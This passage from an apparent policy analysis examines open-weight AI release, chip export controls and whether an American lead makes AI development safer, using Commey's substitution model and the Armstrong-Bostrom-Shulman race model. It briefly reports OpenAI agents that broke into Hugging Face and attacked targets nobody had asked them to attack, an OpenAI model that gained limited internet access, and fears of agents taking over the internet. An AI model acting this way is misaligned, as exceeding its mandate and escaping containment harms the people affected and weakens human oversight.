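Commey's paper models the dispute mathematically, using three groups. If a lab withholds an AI model, skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for a substitute, perhaps by stealing one or buying access through a middleman. Defenders can look for a substitute too. Opportunistic attackers have few ways to find one and mostly use whatever is public.

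Each of the first two groups has a substitution rate, λ, which says how quickly it finds something good enough. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after *t* years is:

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates for obtaining a substitute for a withheld model are 0.95 per year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of withholding, attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing the model at once would have given it to both groups, so publication raises the chance of access by 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

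Commey's main result is that withholding a model gives skilled attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. When defenders find substitutes faster, withholding delays attackers more than it delays defenders. In another of Commey's examples, attackers wait an average of five years for a substitute and defenders wait eight months. After one year, publishing adds 3.7 times as much access for attackers as for defenders.

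A lab cannot decide what to do from this result alone. Attackers might get more use out of the same model, and opportunistic attackers, who had no substitute, gain almost the full 100 points. Commey therefore adds the expected harm from misuse, the benefits of wider access and a penalty for being unable to recall the weights, then compares four policies. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Score with the main assumptions | Share of 2,048 sets of assumptions where it was best |
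|---|---|---|
| Give selected defenders the model first, then publish with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Publish at once with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Keep the model closed | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Publish at once with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the range of assumptions instead of estimating it from data, so these shares are not probabilities. With wider ranges, keeping the model closed was best 32.3% of the time. The cost of a catastrophe is also an input. Someone who thinks open weights could contribute to a pandemic can enter a cost large enough to make closed access the best option. The calculation cannot be used to check that belief. It is more useful for working out which facts matter.

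### Applying the model to GLM-5.2

On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had been selling since February 2026. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2's weights private that June, a company looking for flaws in its own software could still have used Opus for similar help. An attacker could have tried Opus too, but would have had to get around Anthropic's filters and avoid a ban.

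For this kind of work, defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. Withholding GLM-5.2 would therefore have delayed attackers more than defenders, the opposite of the result with Commey's main rates. The same should be true of most models that trail a widely sold American one, and the gap gives defenders time to use the better model first.

The argument doesn't cover Hugging Face's staff, whose work the American filters blocked, or defenders who can't afford Claude or can't legally send their data to an American company. Withholding GLM-5.2 would have hurt all of them, but not a state agency with an equally good model of its own.

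The delay would also have been short. Forty-one days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Moonshot published Kimi K3, which is better at hacking. One Chinese lab can't gain much time by withholding a model when its competitors publish theirs. Commey's calculation only partly accounts for this because it assumes attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, whereas K3 gave both one on the same day.

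GLM-5.2 also falls between Commey's two kinds of open release. Its safeguards cover some openly malicious requests but few dual-use ones, so it may be closer to the worst-scoring policy in the table than to the one that most often scored best.

Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 looks more like Commey's best-scoring policy, but two weeks is very short. A head start works only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the lab publishes. With a deployment rate μ and a head start of τ years, the chance of that is:

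μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the attackers' rate. Commey's main value for μ is 2.5, which means defenders take about five months on average. Even if Z.ai had given defenders the model on the first day, two weeks would have been enough only 9% of the time, compared with 60% for six months. If defenders needed two years on average, as they might for vaccines, even six months would be enough only 18% of the time.

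### Where export controls can still help

Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Khawam accepts this but argues in the September 2026 analysis that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, where someone can still restrict access.

Khawam opens with the June order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. An essay in the Harvard Law Review explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license. The law is unsettled on whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, but the order had an immediate effect because Anthropic ran the models itself. The department has no comparable company to write to about Kimi K3, since anyone may hold a copy.

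American law has also treated published weights more leniently than secret ones. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration later dropped, would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. A LessWrong essay, also called *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that the rule exempted any model whose weights were public. A developer could have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights, which can't be undone.

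An article in Just Security warns against using export controls on open models to close that gap. Developers would have to check every user's identity, which would end open access, and the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. They also would not bind a Chinese lab that publishes from China. Only Beijing can bind such a lab, and its draft export catalogue may give it the power to do so.

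Chip controls can slow the training of the next model. They might also help after a model is published, because most people will use a model as large as K3 through a hosting company, which could filter requests and keep records much as Anthropic does. The US government could require American hosts to do this without restricting the weights. But a well-funded group could run K3 privately, and many smaller models run on an ordinary computer.

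Gomes proposes building the checks into the hardware, with chips that can prove what kind of work they have done and limit large unapproved jobs. This would work for both open and closed models. It would not cover the millions of chips already in use, and most governments would have to agree to it.

### How much of the risk comes from chip denial?

Chinese labs would probably have published many of these models and developed their main efficiency methods even if they could have bought chips freely. Chip denial therefore caused only a small part of the fall in prices.

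Chip denial is most likely to have added risk in Moonshot's case. The company ran short of capacity within three days of unveiling K3, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). With enough chips, it might have kept K3 closed and sold access to it.

We can roughly estimate what difference that would have made. Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max in mid-August. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3 at the end of August, and Hedlin was listing it among open models by September 24. If at least one of those models is as good as K3 at hacking, the chip shortage made this level of ability public between two weeks and two months early. The average effect is probably smaller, since Moonshot might have published K3 anyway to attract attention. Still, two months would be a large part of the four to seven months that defenders have to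 prepare.

Chip denial may also have made K3 less dangerous, since Moonshot could presumably have trained a stronger model with more chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused the company of using Nvidia GB300s, which the controls should have kept from it, and of distilling Anthropic's Fable. If he is right about the chips, better enforcement would have weakened or delayed K3.

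The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 did so much worse at hacking than at general work. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of it. A lab that distills because it is short of chips might therefore publish a model that is unusually weak at hacking. But this is only a guess about K3. Moonshot may simply not have trained it much for hacking and, judging by GLM-5.3, a Chinese lab can make up the difference quickly.

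According to an essay in Lawfare, it is a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead. The gap in hacking ability narrowed while the chip controls were in force, but it might have narrowed faster if Chinese labs could have bought all the chips they wanted.

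## Does a larger American lead make AI development safer?

Chip denial could also reduce risk by changing how American labs behave. A company that is well ahead can hold a model back for months to test it, but one that expects a rival to overtake it next month may feel it has no time. If the controls keep Chinese labs further behind, American labs can be more careful, however the controls affect safety in China.

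For now the lead is short. CAISI estimated in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 trailed the best American models by about eight months.

### The argument for buying time

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, made an early version of the argument. It warned that democracies and their rivals would abandon caution in a tight race because each would fear the other winning. On this view, every month of lead makes a disaster less likely.

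Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now makes the best-known case for using a lead this way, but he first defended the controls for another reason. His *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips to build and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He feared that if China could get the chips, both countries would have such AI and China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. Denying China the chips, he argued, would leave the United States and its allies as the only ones with such AI, at least for a while, and they might then use it to build better AI and make their lead last.

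That is an argument about military power. Amodei did not claim that American companies would use their lead to slow down. Elsewhere in the essay, he observed that when AI companies find a cheaper way to train a model, they spend the whole saving on training a smarter one. They might likewise use a lead over China to train smarter models instead of slowing down.

He also thought a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Nanos and colleagues estimate that smugglers have since brought roughly that many into China, though they rely on private data.

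By September 2026, Amodei was making his case on safety grounds. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

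Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so researchers had little dangerous behavior to study, but now they have plenty. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. If so, a lead is more useful for safety now than it was when the controls began.

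Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead (discussed in Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). A lead of eight months would not cover even one extra year. Anthropic has argued that stopping distillation and evasion of the export controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, the amount of time Amodei wants.

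But American labs use up their lead when they slow down for safety. If they are 18 months ahead and take 18 extra months for safety work, they end up even with China. Amodei wants to slow down and also keep the American lead, and a larger lead alone can't make both possible.

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs might slow down a little too, even without an agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that they would have less capable American models to draw on. If a six-month American delay slowed Chinese labs by two months, for example, the American lead would shrink by only four months.

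### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman present a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety.

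A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility to the rival. A team with hostility 0 does not care who wins, while a team with hostility 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to cut corners and overtake it. If the leader has a lead of Δ and chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by reducing its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as:

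*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The second team would have to reduce its safety to 0.3 to win, which gives it a payoff of 0.3. Losing also gives it 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by cutting safety to win. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the second team could have won at 0.4, and losing would have given it only 0.36.

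Now suppose that chip denial raises the lead to 0.3 but also hostility to 0.8. Safety falls to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the chance of a disaster rises from 50% to 62.5%. The leader takes more risk despite being further ahead, because the second team is now much more willing to take risks. Since the lead grew by half, denial would have made the leader safer only if hostility had stayed below 0.6.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured hostility on such a scale. The controls seem to have delayed the first US-China safety talks, but the two governments later reached agreements with the controls still in place, so assuming that hostility doubles may be too pessimistic. The formula is still useful because it compares the lead, which supporters of denial usually talk about, with hostility, which opponents usually talk about. The result depends on which of the two grows by the larger proportion.

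Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows its lead is small has a clear reason to cut corners.

### How much time does safety take?

In the model, the size of a lead is relative to the time that complete safety would take. To use a lead in months, we have to divide it by that time, and people disagree enormously about how long it is.

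Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would reduce the American advantage by perhaps 1% or 2%. In that calculation, the United States starts with roughly ten times China's compute and would still have about 9.8 times as much. At the other extreme, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. Amodei's year or two falls between these positions.

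The table applies the formula to three illustrative lengths of time, with hostility at its maximum of 1.

| Time needed for complete safety | Safety with an 8-month lead | Safety with an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 years | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 10 years | 0.07 | 0.15 |

A longer lead helps most in the middle row. If making AI safe takes little time, the United States already has enough time without chip denial. If it takes ten years, even an 18-month lead leaves most of the danger.

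Lifland concludes that the United States will probably need an agreement with China because the American lead is far too short. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, Lifland would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

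### The nearest rival is American

In the model, only the lead over the second-best team matters, wherever that team is. In 2026 that team is in the United States. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of American companies racing one another for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic currently winning. Chip denial does not widen Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

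If Washington made all the American labs slow down together, they would behave more like a single team, and their lead over China would limit how much they could slow down. The buying-time argument therefore depends on two policies: chip denial to create the lead, and domestic rules or an agreement among the labs to make them use it for safety. Amodei's plan includes both. He wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and he acknowledges that they would need government help because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.

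The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so it leaves out the harm people could do with a weaker open model. In the model, the second team can't negotiate, steal the leader's work or attack the leader's chip supply, and the leader knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is. A real lab that underestimates the danger may see no reason to use its lead for safety, however large that lead is.

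### What American labs did in 2026

In July, 1,224 employees of the leading labs signed a letter calling for the labs to be able to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him and reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August because of the Hugging Face attack.

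OpenAI planned for the August pause to last two weeks. It covered some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. On September 3, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a major advance. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

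The two pauses total about 25 days. Even if OpenAI had made no progress on those days, it would have lost only about a tenth of an eight-month lead, and much of its work continued during the August pause. Both pauses followed security failures, so they look more like responses to those failures than a decision to use a lead for safety. OpenAI paused even though Anthropic was competing closely, which suggests that a lab doesn't need to be far ahead to stop for a week or two.

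Anthropic provides better evidence that a leader will slow down by choice. On November 30 it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests investors did not mind, though one day's price is weak evidence of what caution costs.

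The delays are small compared with the year or two that Amodei wants. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it as AI took over more of the research. The six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. These are median results from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the second estimate is slightly too low.

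In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring every frontier lab to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. By Lifland's estimate, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The current eight-month lead would cover either delay. Amodei seems to agree that the lead already allows some delay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases him as replying to worries about China that the American advantage is big enough for reasonable precautions. Amodei also backs three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

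The United States could adopt at least one substantial safety measure without a larger lead. It has not done so, which suggests that a lack of time is not the only obstacle.

### What the government did

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his earlier proposal to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December.

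This is real progress on oversight, but auditors alone do not make a lab train its next model more slowly. A binding rule could, but on November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month, he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

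That condition fits the buying-time argument, since a bigger lead should make guardrails easier to accept. But a government can always decide that its lead is too small. The United States was ahead in May when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the country stay ahead, as Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. It was also ahead in June when he called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

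Politicians and companies argue that their country must win the AI race first and can deal with safety afterward, a view that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cited competition with China when they advised the Trump administration on its AI policy in 2025, and OpenAI warned that state rules could undermine national security. Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, where regulators removed a blanket licensing requirement from their 2023 chatbot rules but kept strict controls on content.

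Abiri's main objection is that leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains very little. Abiri criticizes deregulation, not chip controls, and a supporter of the controls could accept nearly all of the article. If leads disappear quickly, that may be a reason to protect them by withholding chips instead of weakening safety rules.

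### Sebastian Mallaby's change of mind

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations supported the chip controls in January 2023 because he thought they could keep China from building frontier AI. In 2026 he changed his mind, telling The Wire China that the controls had slowed China somewhat but that he saw little benefit in them because China was only "six months behind."

Mallaby's trip to China contributed to this change. Friends who had worked in the Biden administration had led him to expect little interest in AI safety there, but people raised the subject without prompting. He admits that this evidence is thin. He spent eight days in the country and had about 30 conversations, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster.

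Mallaby distinguishes between the danger posed by China and the danger of criminals and terrorists using powerful AI. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other but also cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. He wants the United States and China to make a similar agreement, under which both governments would review models before release and stop developers from publishing the weights of the most dangerous ones. A larger American lead would do little to keep powerful AI from criminals and terrorists if it only meant that a Chinese lab published a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos a few months later.

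Mallaby would keep the controls for now and offer to loosen or remove them if that helped to secure an agreement.

The Wire China also reports objections from two people Mallaby respects. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, doubts the comparison with nuclear weapons, because inspectors can tell a reactor from a bomb but the same AI model can do both harmless and dangerous work. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who favors maximum pressure, thinks Mallaby is judging the controls too early. He argues that a chip shortage should hurt Chinese labs more as frontier models need more compute, and that the labs will find it harder to make up the difference by distillation if American companies restrict access to their best models.

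The delays that Moonshot and Z.ai expect in their next releases give some support to McGuire's reply. Mallaby's "six months" is also China's lag with the controls in place, and without them the gap might be smaller or might not exist. But McGuire predicts that the American lead will grow, and in hacking it shrank between 2025 and 2026.

### Could a larger lead provoke China?

In January 2025, Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo argued that an AI arms race between the United States and China would have no winner. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in the Cairo Review later that year, develops that argument. According to the essay, chip controls have cost the semiconductor industry hundreds of billions of dollars, though it gives no breakdown of that total. The essay also attributes China's restrictions on exports of rare earths and other minerals to the controls, and argues that Chinese companies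 still build advanced AI despite them.

Its more serious warning is that successful controls could provoke China to attack. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to an AI that would give the United States a decisive and permanent advantage, it might attack American data centers, by hacking or by force, or move against Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made. Chinese leaders might do this even if they were wrong about the technology, as long as they believed that waiting was more dangerous.

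Bauschard likewise argues that, under Amodei's plan, a lead that Americans see as a safety margin could look to China like "a closing window." The race model cannot represent this danger because the worst its second team can do is cut corners on safety.

A lead of a few months is unlikely to look decisive. A longer lead, such as the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, would give American labs more time for safety work, but it would also be more dangerous because Beijing would have more reason to worry. Supporters of a larger lead could reply that China might become just as reckless if it pulled ahead, or if the two countries were level and each expected the other to win next month.

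A Cairo Review essay proposes regular talks about advanced AI and suggests that Washington build trust by reducing its controls on inference hardware. It also cites Amodei's 2017 warning that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He still regards the race as dangerous, but now wants the United States to stay ahead while it seeks an agreement.

### Using chips as a bargaining chip

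Bessent told CNBC that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails only because of the American lead, Lawder reports. Anthropic also argues that a larger lead would help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety. On this view, a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to accept a mutual slowdown, and Washington should not give up its main advantage before negotiations begin.

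Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to use the threat of holding China back to encourage a deal that binds both countries. This is a problem for Amodei, who wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls," because if both countries slowed down equally and the controls stayed in place, Beijing would be agreeing to remain behind.

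A threat to withhold chips also works only as long as China needs them. Vandenbroeck and co-workers warn in an online essay that the controls may slow China's technological progress at first and then speed it up. If China's chip industry catches up, the United States and its partners would have less leverage. Rhodium's scenarios fit this concern, since American policy makes much less difference to the compute gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows well.

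Selling more chips might not preserve the leverage, because Beijing was pursuing self-reliance long before the controls and would probably continue. But denial gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei even when its chips are worse, and those sales help pay for better ones. If Washington wants to trade chips for safety, as Mallaby suggests, it will probably get more in return now than after Chinese factories can supply the country's labs.
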